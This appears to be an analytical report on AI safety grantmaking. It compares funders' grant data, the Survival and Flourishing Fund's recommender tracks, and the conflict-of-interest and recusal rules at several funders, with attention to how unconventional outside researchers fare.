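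Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators recommend any organisation, whether or not it has applied. This helps people the evaluators already know. But the platform also imports applications from Manifund and elsewhere, so someone they don't know who posts a proposal there gets a second set of readers without applying again.

Counting grants instead of dollars gives a very different result. BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, while Coefficient's public lists for the year contained 88. Much of the money that strangers can't apply for goes to established organisations in sums larger than any unknown individual would ask for, so the 8 per cent figure makes outsiders' position look worse than it is.

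Most of BlueDot's grants are tiny, however. Its rapid grants average about $3,000, which might pay for computing time or a trip to a conference. It has also made 95 career transition grants, averaging about $59,000, to people who want to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. The LTFF, which paid Turner and the other theorists in 2019, made 100 to 200 grants a year up to 2024 but only 20 in 2025. An outsider who needs a few thousand dollars is probably better off than before, but one who wants a year's salary to develop an unconventional theory has lost the fund with the clearest record of paying for that. The LTFF's successor has not yet published any grants.

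### Who backed whom in the 2025 S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant list for 2025 is unusually informative because it breaks down every recommendation by group of recommenders. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that in 2024 SFF added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its Main Track, for applications that serve those two values, and gave each track its own recommenders. Recommenders may evaluate any eligible application, and in 2025 they often evaluated applications from other tracks, so the tracks are more useful as three groups of judges than as three subjects.

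According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the round produced $34.33 million in recommendations. Six recommenders on the Main Track accounted for $14.97 million, three on the Freedom Track for $13.99 million, and three on the Fairness Track for $1.8 million. The simulated average accounted for the other $3.58 million.

The clearest disagreements concerned two groups with unusual approaches to alignment. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks to other sciences for ideas about AI. ACS Research studies alignment in complex systems, where many agents interact. The table compares them with four other groups that do or support theoretical work. Timaeus and the Topos Institute draw on branches of pure mathematics, AFFINE supports research on the foundations of agency, and Live Theory is a small theory project. None of the six received anything from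 the Fairness Track.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average | Total | Part that depends on matching donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| AFFINE (two projects) | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 | $0 |
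| Topos Institute | $7,000 | $211,000 | $2,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| Live Theory | $69,000 | $59,000 | $0 | $128,000 | $70,000 |

The Freedom Track recommended over 80 times as much for PIBBSS as the Main Track did, and 40 times as much for ACS Research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant also came mostly from the Freedom Track. If SFF had used only the Main Track, PIBBSS and ACS Research might have received almost nothing. Defenders of the champion rule would hope for this result, since a few enthusiasts funded work that a larger group of judges mostly did not.

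SFF does not reveal whether PIBBSS had a single champion on the Freedom Track or the support of all three recommenders. The small contribution from the Main Track also does not prove that recommenders there disliked PIBBSS. Because recommenders took turns, one who rather liked PIBBSS had little reason to add money once others had provided a million dollars.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the groups that would have received a substantial extra sum in a simulated round with $5 million or $15 million more to give. PIBBSS isn't on the list, which suggests that its supporters had given it about as much as they thought worthwhile and that no other recommender wanted to add a large amount. The others may have been lukewarm about PIBBSS, or its needs may already have been met.

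The zeros in the simulated average are weak evidence, because its budget was so small that 57 of the 88 grants received nothing. More than two fifths of the money went to three recipients: FAR AI, which does technical safety research; the Centre for the Governance of AI; and a centre that trains journalists to cover AI. The full $34 million would have funded grants much further down the list, possibly including PIBBSS.

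Much of the money was also conditional. PIBBSS's unconditional recommendation was only $20,000, the amount of its earlier Speculation Grant. To claim another $994,000 from Tallinn, it had to raise the same amount from other donors. ACS Research had chosen a more generous rate, $1.50 from Tallinn for each outside dollar, and needed to raise $204,000. How much a champion's support helped these groups therefore depended on how far they could persuade other donors, which is easier for a well-connected group. The algorithm also favoured applicants who accepted matching, because it counted the outside money as part of the benefit.

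### Whether champions favoured theory

Two striking rows could be exceptions, so the total for all the small theory groups matters too. The six in the table, together with Wentworth, Lorell, CORAL, Payor and the Eisenstat Research Program, received about $4 million, or 12 per cent of the round. Choosing these eleven is a judgment call, since PIBBSS and ACS Research do more than theory and other recipients also do some theory.

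The Freedom Track gave 20 per cent of its money to the eleven and the Main Track gave 5 per cent, while the simulated average would have given 10 per cent. Without PIBBSS and ACS Research, the Freedom Track's figure falls to 8 per cent and the simulated average stays at 10 per cent. Champions apparently made a large difference to these two medium-sized groups with unusual programmes, but the lone theorists and smallest groups would have done about as well under averaging.

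This result fits poorly with a simple version of the defenders' case, in which solitary thinkers most need a champion. It fits better if the recommenders as a group already respected that kind of work, because averaging hurts research that judges disagree about, and they would disagree little about a lone theorist whom most of them admire.

Thirty of the 88 grants came entirely from one track, with nothing from the other two or the average, and not all of them were for unconventional work. They included $289,000 for MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, and $754,000 for SecureBio, which works on defences against pandemics. Neither is an unusual cause among people who worry about catastrophic risks. A champion rule protects whatever a champion values, which will sometimes be unconventional research and sometimes a well-established organisation that the others considered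 adequately funded.

The Fairness Track's grants suggest that the choice of champions matters at least as much as the rule. The track recommended $170,000 for a Cornell University laboratory that works on responsible AI, while the recommended amount was zero on the other two tracks and under the average. Such an academic group might be an outsider to the people who usually distribute alignment money. But the three Fairness Track recommenders directed only about $600,000 each, compared with $2.5 million each on the Main Track and $4.7 million each on the Freedom Track. Applicants whose natural supporters were on the Fairness Track therefore had much less money available to them.

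SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend only $2 million to $4 million and the Fairness Track about the same. The gap arose because the results depend on how far the funder defers to each recommender, as well as on the recommenders' own curves. A recommender who is alone in backing an unusual project can give it only as much money as the funder trusts them to direct, so the outcome depends on trust in the recommenders as well as in the applicants.

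### The 2026 round

The pattern became more pronounced in 2026. Manifund gives these totals for the main round, after SFF revised some of them downwards:

| Source of the recommendations | 2025 | 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $13.49 million | 21% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $31.22 million | 49% |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $8.02 million | 13% |
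| Simulated average | $3.58 million | $10.40 million | 16% |
| Total | $34.33 million | $63.13 million | |

SFF had again estimated $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, which ended up with about half of all the money. This doesn't show that unconventional research had a very good year, because in 2025 the track also recommended $749,000 for the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institution, and over half a million dollars each for several policy groups. The track is named for the values it is meant to serve, so its support is little evidence of whether other alignment researchers accept a grantee's assumptions.

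The simulated average's share rose from 10 to 16 per cent, which makes the system slightly more favourable to projects that everyone likes moderately. It should also make the average a better guide to which grants needed a champion, because receiving nothing from the average is more informative when it has $10 million to allocate than when it had less than $4 million.

### Applicants who leave no record

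Grant lists leave out rejected applicants, so they can't show who would have been funded under different rules. SFF's simulation of a larger budget partly fills this gap. It includes the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which is missing from the published recommendations but would have received $510,000 if the budget had been $15 million larger. Most of the other applicants it lists had already won something in the round, and the largest addition, $1.21 million, would have gone to METR, a well-known tester of AI models. Since these near misses were mostly organisations that recommenders already valued, they are weak evidence of how SFF treats applicants the recommenders don't know.

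Strangers were probably rejected before their applications reached the recommenders. The 2026 round led to 115 recommendations from the 200 or more applications that Mowshowitz counted. If those figures describe the same pool, an applicant who reached the recommenders had about an even chance of getting some money. The success rate among all applicants could be far lower, but SFF does not publish it.

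The British Alignment Project shows how much a success rate depends on whether it counts all applicants or only those shortlisted. Grants went to 60 of the 101 shortlisted applicants, or 59 per cent, but to at most 7.5 per cent of the 800 or more who applied. If the institute had published only the second stage, its success rate would have looked about eight times as high. Its early filter assessed proposals, while SFF's relies on the Speculators' judgment, but an applicant can't tell from either funder's list of winners how fair the filter was.

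Even with a full list of rejected applicants, it would be hard to tell whether the funder had missed good people or sensibly turned down weak ones. Li's method of judging rejected applications by later papers would rarely work here, because an independent researcher who loses a salary may publish nothing.

Grant lists also seldom describe the research. Nearly every SFF recommendation in 2025 was for "general support", which gives the recipient freedom but doesn't identify the research agenda. Readers need to know what CORAL or Live Theory does before they can classify it as unconventional, and reasonable people would classify some recipients differently. Any total for unconventional research, including the 12 per cent above, depends on these classifications.

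The records also have gaps. The LTFF's public database lacks about 123 of the fund's 823 grants. In October, Coefficient's lists for 2026 totalled $287 million but omitted three commitments worth more than $240 million together: $160 million for Resolution; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

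Tsimerman's institute is relevant to any count of insiders because he won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for work outside alignment. A grant to him suggests that a funder can fund someone without having followed them for years on an alignment forum. But few outsiders have credentials like his, and the grant doesn't show whether somebody at Coefficient already knew him.

Funders could improve these records with little effort. Before reading an application, each evaluator could note whether they know the applicant personally, know only the applicant's writing, or know neither. The funder could then publish the success rate for each group. A gap between the groups would not prove favouritism, since the insiders might be better or easier to judge, but the rates would at least give critics and defenders of reputation-based funding some data to argue from. Funders could also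 use the notes to count how many heterodox agendas came from people whom nobody on the panel knew.

### One funder's share

Based on Manifund's estimates, Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the thirteen funders' giving in 2025 and will provide about 54 per cent in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share of a market and adding up the results. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. By this measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and will have 3 in 2026, or about 5 if Coefficient's AI giving stays at its 2025 level rather than rising.

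When one funder dominates a field, research it overlooks can easily go unfunded. Programme officers have limited time and make some mistakes, and one officer's doubts may end an organisation if no other funder could replace the grant. Researchers who expect one funder to decide their future also have a reason to choose subjects it is known to favour, so they can abandon an agenda before anybody rejects it. Coefficient's large staff can argue among themselves, but they share an employer and a strategy, which makes them less independent than people at separate institutions.

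Suppose that any funder has a 20 per cent chance of seeing the merit of an odd but good agenda. If one funder has $2 million available for it, the researchers have a 20 per cent chance of getting $2 million. If two funders have $1 million each and judge independently, the researchers have a 36 per cent chance of getting at least $1 million. The expected amount is $400,000 either way. Splitting the money makes it more likely that the agenda gets some funding, which matters if researchers need a first grant to prove themselves. It also makes a full $2 million much less likely, at 4 per cent, so it suits a small theory group better than a laboratory that can't start work with half its budget.

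There are also good arguments against creating a new funder. It would need staff, and experienced grantmakers are scarce. If it hires them from Coefficient or the same social circle, it may reproduce the old blind spots at extra cost. Inexperienced staff would probably choose worse grants for some years. Separate funders can also pay twice for the same thing, or each wait for the other to go first. The unilateralist's curse still applies too. In the earlier example, a second independent funder raises the chance that somebody funds the harmful project from 16 to 29 per cent.

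The last objection applies more to a hundred independent funders than to five or ten. A few large institutions can discuss possible harms before they make grants, while a single dominant one may have no peer with enough standing to talk it out of a mistake. The objection about staff seems harder to answer. Nate Soares and Mowshowitz both evaluate for Lightcone Commons and previously did so for SFF, so in their case the second funder added no new evaluators. A new funder helps outsiders most if its evaluators read different things and know different people than existing funders' evaluators do.

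The number of donors matters less than the number of independent judges. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the 2026 SFF round, so recommenders outside Coefficient helped direct part of the fortune that is Coefficient's main source of funds. This did not reduce the field's dependence on his wealth, but some applicants whom Coefficient's staff might have rejected had another way to get it.

Another danger is dependence on a few fortunes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would simultaneously reduce what several apparently separate funders could give.

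Such swings in funding affect outsiders' chances proportionally more than insiders'. In the model of unequal information, 13 per cent of insiders and 3.4 per cent of outsiders cleared the funder's bar of 1. If money runs short and the bar rises to 1.2, the insiders' success rate falls by about a third, to 9 per cent, while the outsiders' falls by more than half, to 1.4 per cent. If new money lowers the bar to 0.8, the insiders' rate rises to 19 per cent and the outsiders' doubles to 7 per cent. Those gains depend on the funder having enough staff to read the extra applications. A funder that gets more money without hiring anyone may make larger grants to the people it already knows.

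## Conflict-of-interest rules and what they change

A conflict of interest is a tie between an evaluator and an applicant that could bias a funding decision or appear to. Funders mainly handle these ties through disclosure (telling colleagues or the public about the tie) and recusal (withdrawing from the decision). Some funders require evaluators to tell colleagues about their ties to applicants before a decision.

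Conflict-of-interest rules directly affect only insiders, since evaluators have no ties to strangers, but they can still help outsiders. In the model of unequal information, a small bonus for friends nearly halved outsiders' chances when money was short, and a rule that removed the bonus would restore those chances. The same rule might keep the one person who understands an unconventional insider's work from evaluating it.

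### Four sets of rules

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) drafted unusually specific conflict-of-interest rules. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) presents a version that Habryka prepared with the other managers and some staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The managers expected many of their grants to go to people they already had a relationship with, so they kept the grounds for recusal narrow and promised to be open about their ties instead.

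The draft defined close friends as people who spent about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group. A collaboration counted if it involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work, and a past romance counted if it had lasted longer than about two weeks or three dates. The draft also encouraged managers to mention influences that are harder to measure, such as an old quarrel, a large favour or a week-long silent retreat with the applicant. An ordinary friendship did not require disclosure or recusal.

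EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, later adopted an internal policy with much broader grounds for recusal. Coefficient Giving has its own policy, and S-process recommenders followed another rule in a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million.

| Rules | What evaluators disclose, and to whom | When they must withdraw | What they may still do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF draft, 2020 | Partners, family, housemates, close friends and major collaborators, to the other managers | For close family, and for partners, current or from the past year | Give information; the draft removed only the vote | Most lesser ties, if the fund makes the grant; recusals stay private |
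| EA Funds internal policy | Any tie that could cause serious bias or seem to, to the fund's chair, without having to state what kind of tie it is | By default, for any such tie, unless nobody else can evaluate the grant well | Answer questions and offer an opinion, as a referee would | Nothing, unless the fund chooses to publish it |
| Coefficient Giving | Family, partners, close friends, mentors, past employers and financial interests, in a list for the legal team | When the legal team considers it necessary | Depends on the remedy | The policy creates no duty to publish individual ties |
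| S-process, 2021 | Any conflict, to the other recommenders, who vote on it | Whenever they have a conflict | Answer questions, but not fund the applicant or otherwise join the discussion | The fund's 2025 grant list shows no conflicts, and some recommenders are anonymous |

The LTFF draft kept recusals private, so donors would have learned when a grant went to a manager's housemate but not when one went to a manager's husband. This was partly justified because the husband's grant would not have depended on the manager's vote, but the public would have known least about the closest ties.

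The EA Funds policy was meant to spare managers the awkwardness of judging a colleague's friend. Recused managers gave up access to the document in which the others discussed the application, so that the others could write frankly. If the applicant was a manager's partner or best friend, the others also voted in that document instead of in their usual shared table. A manager who seriously violated the rules could lose the post.

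Coefficient Giving leaves more to judgment. Its grant investigators update their lists at least once a year, and the legal team recommends a remedy for each conflict. The remedy may be to have the investigator tell the people who approve the grant, to bring in an independent reviewer, or to exclude the investigator. The choice depends on how strong the tie is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. The 2025 version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, also treated supervising someone else's investigation of a friend's grant as a conflict, so an investigator couldn't solve the problem just by handing the investigation to a subordinate.

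### The 2020 argument over recusal

Habryka thought recusal was a bad tool for a small fund. In reply to comments on the draft, he explained that for most applications only one or two managers knew enough about the project and the applicant to judge them, and that these managers were also the most likely to have a conflict. All the managers worked part-time and could discuss each grant together for at most about an hour.

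Habryka expected that if the informed manager withdrew, the others would either approve the grant on that manager's word or turn it down. Their approval would look like several independent opinions but would really rest on trust in a colleague. Turning such grants down would mean missing what he believed were the fund's most valuable opportunities. He also thought a strict rule would punish grantmakers for getting to know promising researchers, and researchers for working with grantmakers.

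According to Habryka, donors would also find it hard to notice when a recusal had prevented a good grant, whereas they could read about a disclosed tie and complain. He preferred to start with fairly permissive rules, publish the ties and let donors object to particular grants. When a grant involved a conflict of interest, the managers would seek more references and outside opinions, and would be more willing to block it if it seemed to result from the relationship. They might also give the conflicted manager's vote less weight.

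His main example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy think tank at Georgetown University. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy staff had worked on the projects from which the centre grew, and some later joined it. They therefore knew the most when Open Philanthropy decided on its grants. This is a fair example of useful inside knowledge, but a policy think tank is hardly unconventional, and plenty of people outside Open Philanthropy could have judged a proposal for one.

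Several commenters thought the draft was far too lax:

- Will Bradshaw thought that a close friendship or an active collaboration should obviously lead to recusal, and an ordinary friendship to disclosure.
- Ozzie Gooen suggested that one manager could deal with the applicant while another decided, much as a company has different people interview a candidate whom an employee has recommended. Friends would also feel less awkward if they knew the manager was not judging them.
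- Jonas Vollmer saw hardly any cost, because a recused manager could still supply information and the others would have to investigate more thoroughly.
- Larks, a pseudonymous commenter, objected that if colleagues simply took the recused manager's word, the policy would achieve nothing. A US Supreme Court judge who steps aside takes no part in the debate either. Larks wanted the other managers to research the application themselves, partly to avoid an unfair preference for people "in the community".

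Ben Pace defended Habryka's approach by pointing out that many chief executives make sensible decisions about whom to move or dismiss, even though they often work closely with their senior staff for years and may be good friends with them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chief executive and the board will usually see the results of keeping an incompetent friend, whereas a fund may never find out whether a theory of agency was worth a year's salary.

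Hamish Hobbs was concerned more with whether people outside the fund could trust its judgment than with who judges best. He thought much of the damage from conflicts comes from lost trust, even where nobody has misused their power. His test was whether the customers of an average pub would find a decision fishy. He proposed that managers tell a third party about any tie that might look bad. The third party would choose a remedy and keep a confidential record, as the Australian public service does.

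Habryka had suggested a small external board, but he became doubtful as the discussion went on. He thought its members would have even less time than the managers, and he had often seen dysfunctional organisations create one board after another until nobody was responsible for anything. Coefficient's arrangement partly addresses this worry because its legal team is already on the payroll and doesn't have to judge the research, but a fund of five part-time managers has no legal team.

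Vollmer later became executive director of EA Funds. Its internal policy made recusal the default, as he and the other critics had wanted. In the hardest cases it followed Habryka's view instead, calling for a conflicted evaluation when the alternative was no evaluation or a much worse one.

Neither side had much evidence. Li's finding that the benefit of reviewers' expertise outweighed the harm from their favouritism supports Habryka a little, although her reviewers were not judging their friends. In the Swedish fellowship studies, applicants with ties to the committee received a bonus even though the connected members did not score them, which is a problem for both sides. Recusal may therefore achieve little unless the remaining evaluators research the application independently.

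### A housemate who is the only expert

Suppose a researcher with a new theory of agency applies to a fund with five managers. Only one of them understands the theory, and that manager shares a house with the researcher. Each set of rules handles the case differently:

1. Under the LTFF draft, the expert votes. If the fund makes the grant, its public explanation mentions the shared house.
2. Under the EA Funds policy, the expert withdraws by default. If nobody else can judge the application, EA Funds first considers sending it to another good grantmaker. Failing that, the fund's chair and the executive director discuss the conflict and may consult others, and the fund may then make the grant anyway. The policy gives almost exactly this case as an example.
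3. At Coefficient Giving, the legal team considers whether another reviewer is available. The scarcer the expertise, the stronger the argument for leaving the housemate involved.
4. In the S-process, the housemate may answer questions but can't provide any money. The researcher needs another champion.

The model of unequal information gives a rough idea of which approach leads to better choices. Imagine 100 applicants like this one, each sharing a house with the only manager who understands their field. That manager's estimates of their quality have a reliability of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the other managers' estimates. As before, the fund wants to support people whose quality exceeds 1. The gain is the total amount by which the people it funds exceed that threshold.

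| Who decides | Reliability | Bonus for the housemate | Grants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The housemate, impartially | 0.8 | 0 | 13 | 5.9 |
| The housemate, with mild favouritism | 0.8 | 0.2 | 19 | 5.4 |
| The housemate, with strong favouritism | 0.8 | 0.55 | 31 | 0.7 |
| The other managers, without help | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| The other managers, after learning much of what the housemate knows | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 3.6 |

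If the others learn nothing from the expert, recusal improves the choice only when favouritism is worth more than about 0.55 standard deviations of quality. If they can learn enough to double the reliability of their estimates, that threshold falls to about 0.38. Much of the dispute between Habryka and Vollmer therefore depends on how well managers can pass on what they know. Vollmer assumed they could do it by answering questions. Habryka had never seen a group do it well, and thought it might take hundreds of hours of conversation.

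The table also shows why he valued disclosure. If the other managers knew that the expert overrated housemates by exactly 0.2, they could subtract that amount and get the full gain of 5.9. In practice nobody knows the figure, least of all the expert, so colleagues who learn of a tie know to discount the opinion but not by how much. Even knowing the kind of tie doesn't help them much. Habryka had lived in houses with 18 or more people and had seen less of many of them than of casual acquaintances. He wondered about a separate rule for households of more than about seven.

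If the applicant were a conventional insider who wanted to do standard experiments on trained networks, one of the other managers or an outside referee could probably judge the plan as well as the housemate could, and without the friendship. Recusal would then do almost no harm. It mainly hurts people with unconventional agendas, because the few people who understand an unusual idea tend to include its originator's friends. A strict rule without exceptions would therefore work against the research that defenders want reputation-based funding to protect.

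An exception for sole experts is risky because a manager can become the only expert on a friend's theory just by being the only person who takes it seriously. The fund can't easily distinguish that from real expertise. As a cheap safeguard, it could pay one capable person from outside their circle of friends to study the theory for a few days. That might be excessive for a $30,000 grant, but it seems reasonable before a second or third year of funding.

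### Telling the public

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its public account of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

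The LTFF's later draft would have called for disclosure of the shared house but not recusal, whereas the EA Funds policy would have made recusal the default. Readers of the disclosure could see why Karnofsky might know the laboratory unusually well and why he might be too fond of it, but they could not tell which mattered more. Because the case concerns a prominent organisation with other wealthy backers, it is better evidence of how close these ties could be than of who gets funded to pursue unconventional theories. Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from sitting on grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

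Habryka said that by 2020 Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most of its conflicts of interest because doing so cost too much. Larks replied that this made its work harder to trust, since any decision might now be biased without readers knowing. Larks also thought the LTFF had less excuse for secrecy. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few very rich people, who could ask about private details, whereas the LTFF's many small donors could see only what it published. Larks compared this to the difference between a private company and a publicly listed one.

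The comparison works for donors but not for applicants. Someone deciding whether to spend a week on an application would want to know how many grants go to investigators' friends, whoever supplies the money. A funder could help them without naming anybody by publishing the share of its grants that involved a disclosed tie and how often the evaluator withdrew.

Publishing individual ties can also hurt applicants. One anonymous commenter thought past romances should never become public, because people might not apply if a grant meant exposing their private lives, or might feel pressed to disclose something they later regretted sharing. Michael St Jules suggested that applicants could ask that a particular manager be recused, to keep a tie private. Habryka liked the idea and said applicants would see the fund's explanation before publication and could ask the managers to change it or to vote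 again without the person concerned.

Other readers worried that the draft's references to drugs and to partners' partners would scare off donors. Habryka answered that vague policies had failed. He said that more than half of the clearest cases he had seen of conflicts leading to abuses of power, in effective altruism and elsewhere, arose from romantic relationships, and that the organisations' vaguely worded policies had done almost nothing about them.

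Even the LTFF did not publish rejections or plan conflict statements for them, which Habryka acknowledged would leave many decisions without accountability. A manager can dislike an applicant as well as be friends with one, and his draft mentioned past quarrels, political opponents and rival projects among the things to consider disclosing. The planned system would have told the public about some ties that might have helped an applicant, but not about any that might have led to a rejection.

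### MIRI's grant in 2025

The S-process makes recusal cheaper than a committee vote does, since an applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender with money to direct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round seems to show this. MIRI was an applicant, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both Main Track recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the recommendations for MIRI came from these sources:

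| Source | Recommended for MIRI | Share of that source's total |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $46,000 | 0.3% |
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 | 11% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% |
| Simulated average | $0 | 0% |
| Total | $1,607,000 | 5% |

Bourgon and Soares may have withdrawn, with recommenders on the Freedom Track paying instead, but this is an inference. The fund's announcement doesn't mention recusals, and the rule that conflicted recommenders may not fund an applicant comes from the 2021 round. The uneven split is weak evidence of a recusal, because the Main Track gave just as little to some groups that its recommenders are not known to have led, such as PIBBSS. The other four Main Track recommenders may have preferred different applicants, or seen no need to add to the Freedom Track's money.

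But the figures make it unlikely that MIRI's leaders directed much money to their own organisation. Six recommenders shared almost $15 million, so the two of them probably controlled several million dollars, and at most $46,000 of it went to MIRI. MIRI was also to receive half of the Eisenstat Research Program's grant on the programme's behalf, and the Main Track was the largest source of that grant. A strict conflict rule would also cover this arrangement, though nothing published shows whether Bourgon or Soares took part in the decision.

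If the recommenders had averaged their opinions, recusal could have hurt MIRI. Suppose ten of twelve recommenders give an applicant an average score of 6 and the other two withdraw. If the system counts the missing scores as zeros, the average drops to 5, which could be enough to lose the grant. A funder that uses averages should leave those scores out. The same problem arises in a committee that requires a fixed number of votes. Turn-taking avoids this problem because a recommender who can't fund one applicant spends the money on others.

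That freedom also limits what recusal achieves, because a recommender who is recused from one application keeps their influence over all the others. MIRI's leaders could still direct money to MIRI's allies and withhold it from groups whose strategies they think mistaken. Forbidding this would be strange, since the fund chose them for their opinions.

### Organisations as evaluators

The members of the Advisory Organizations Panel, which commented on disputed grants in the 2026 round, also had ties to the organisation they advised. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), Survival and Flourishing Corp takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps arrange, and it sought advice from organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with.

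The company shares each organisation's answers only with its own staff and the funders. It typically tells Speculators and recommenders only how many opinions were positive and negative. Confidentiality helps because a small organisation might not criticise a powerful one's project if the powerful one could find out. But five of the nine member organisations are themselves anonymous, so a researcher whose grant fails can't find out whether a competitor advised against it.

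The published description of the panel includes no conflict rule for its members, although they can abstain. Three of the four named organisations received recommendations in the 2025 round: $919,000 for FAR AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety. They have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company, and some may compete for money or staff with the projects they assess. The LTFF draft listed such competition as one reason for a manager to disclose a tie.

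According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the company's early messages wrongly described the panel as having a veto because staff were confused about the panel's role. Ethan Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake. The distinction matters for judging conflicts of interest because a competitor with a veto is much more worrying than one whose comments someone else weighs. It would matter less if the company nearly always followed the panel's majority, but the company has not published how often it did.

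The funder expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more chaos, because it would then consider more grants risky. A simple improvement would be to ask each organisation to declare ties and rivalries before it gives an opinion, and to report conflicted opinions separately in the count. This would take a few minutes per grant and would not reveal anybody's identity.

Personal recusal also can't resolve a conflict of interest shared by the whole institution. *bad omens in current ea governance* complains that Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that then included the LTFF, repeatedly used the fund to make grants to its own projects. Its example is a $177,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI in July 2021. The grant may have been excellent, and the managers who approved it may have had no personal ties to the centre. But they all worked within the same charity, so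 removing the conflict would have required an outside evaluator, not just a different manager.

### Shared taste and missing applicants

When an evaluator withdraws because of a conflict of interest, a colleague takes over, and the effect on the decision depends on how differently the colleague thinks. EA Funds, for example, recruited new fund managers in late 2020 by asking existing managers, trustees and other advisers to nominate candidates, who could then suggest others. It received 66 applications from new candidates. Reviewers graded most work samples without knowing who wrote them, and members of the appointing committee recused themselves from some decisions.

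This was a careful process by the standards of conflict rules, but everyone in it had entered through somebody's network. EA Funds relied on networks because it believed that well-connected managers do much better at the job and found that people recommended directly by its own circle outperformed the other candidates on the anonymous tests. This may have produced a very able group of managers who had read the same books and admired the same researchers. If one of them withdrew from judging a friend's application, the remaining judges would still have much the same taste, and no recusal would help an outsider whose agenda they all found odd.

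The 2019 grants to the three theorists show the limits of such rules. The LTFF draft would have required Alex Zhu to disclose that he had run a company with Anand Srinivasan for two years, which he disclosed anyway. Under the later EA Funds policy, a close working relationship would have led to recusal by default. But Zhu's main reason for all three grants was that he learned a lot from talking with the applicants. Under all four sets of rules, neither good conversation nor having read someone's posts for years counts as a conflict of interest, so insiders would keep the advantage of being better known.

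The rules also apply only once somebody is under consideration. Coefficient's investigators must tell their managers about a conflict when an investigation begins, but by then they have usually decided whom to call. The legal team can examine an investigator's tie to the person called, but has no case to review for researchers who were never contacted.

Under the S-process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money to an individual without a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that agrees to receive the grant on the researcher's behalf. In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, acted as fiscal sponsor for John Wentworth and David Lorell. An independent theorist with no ties to such an organisation has to persuade one to help before any recommender can declare a conflict of interest. The fund brings in new recommenders each year and encourages rejected applicants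 to try again, but it gives them no feedback, so an unknown researcher can't learn whether the problem was the plan, how it was written or that nobody knew them.

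## What grantmakers and applicants report

People who have worked for these funds can describe how evaluators treat applicants they have never heard of, which grant lists and conflict rules don't show. But grantmakers and applicants all have something at stake. Grantees depend on the next grant, rejected applicants have a grievance, and former grantmakers may want to defend their own choices. An account deserves the most weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as some of the grantmakers' accounts do.

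### What the S-process rewarded in 2021

Zvi Mowshowitz first served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021 and published a long account of the round. He had many friends among effective altruists but rejected the movement's ethical framework and distrusted its main organisations. He praised the other recommenders' effort and good faith, but thought the movement had largely captured the round, because most of the money went to organisations that displayed their ties to it in their application titles. SFF has no formal connection with effective altruism.

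He listed ten things that would get an applicant more money, but stressed that he did not want applicants to do them. The table groups them and adds their likely effect on someone with an unconventional research agenda.

| What helped in 2021 | Likely effect on an unconventional applicant |
|---|---|
| Applying at all | Outsiders may not know that the round exists |
| Asking for a lot of money, with a credible plan to spend it | A lone theorist needs one salary and can't plausibly ask for a million dollars |
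| Fitting a familiar cause and story of impact | Recommenders have no ready category for a new theory |
| Appearing competent | Early theoretical work offers few results that a non-specialist can check |
| Appearing committed to the funders' causes | Someone who rejects the field's assumptions may look uncommitted |
| Associating with insiders, short of a formal conflict of interest | Insiders with odd ideas gain; strangers need an introduction |
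| Avoiding obvious risks and uncomfortable associations | A quiet theorist has little to fear, an outspoken one more |
| Not being caught in a lie | The same as for everyone else |

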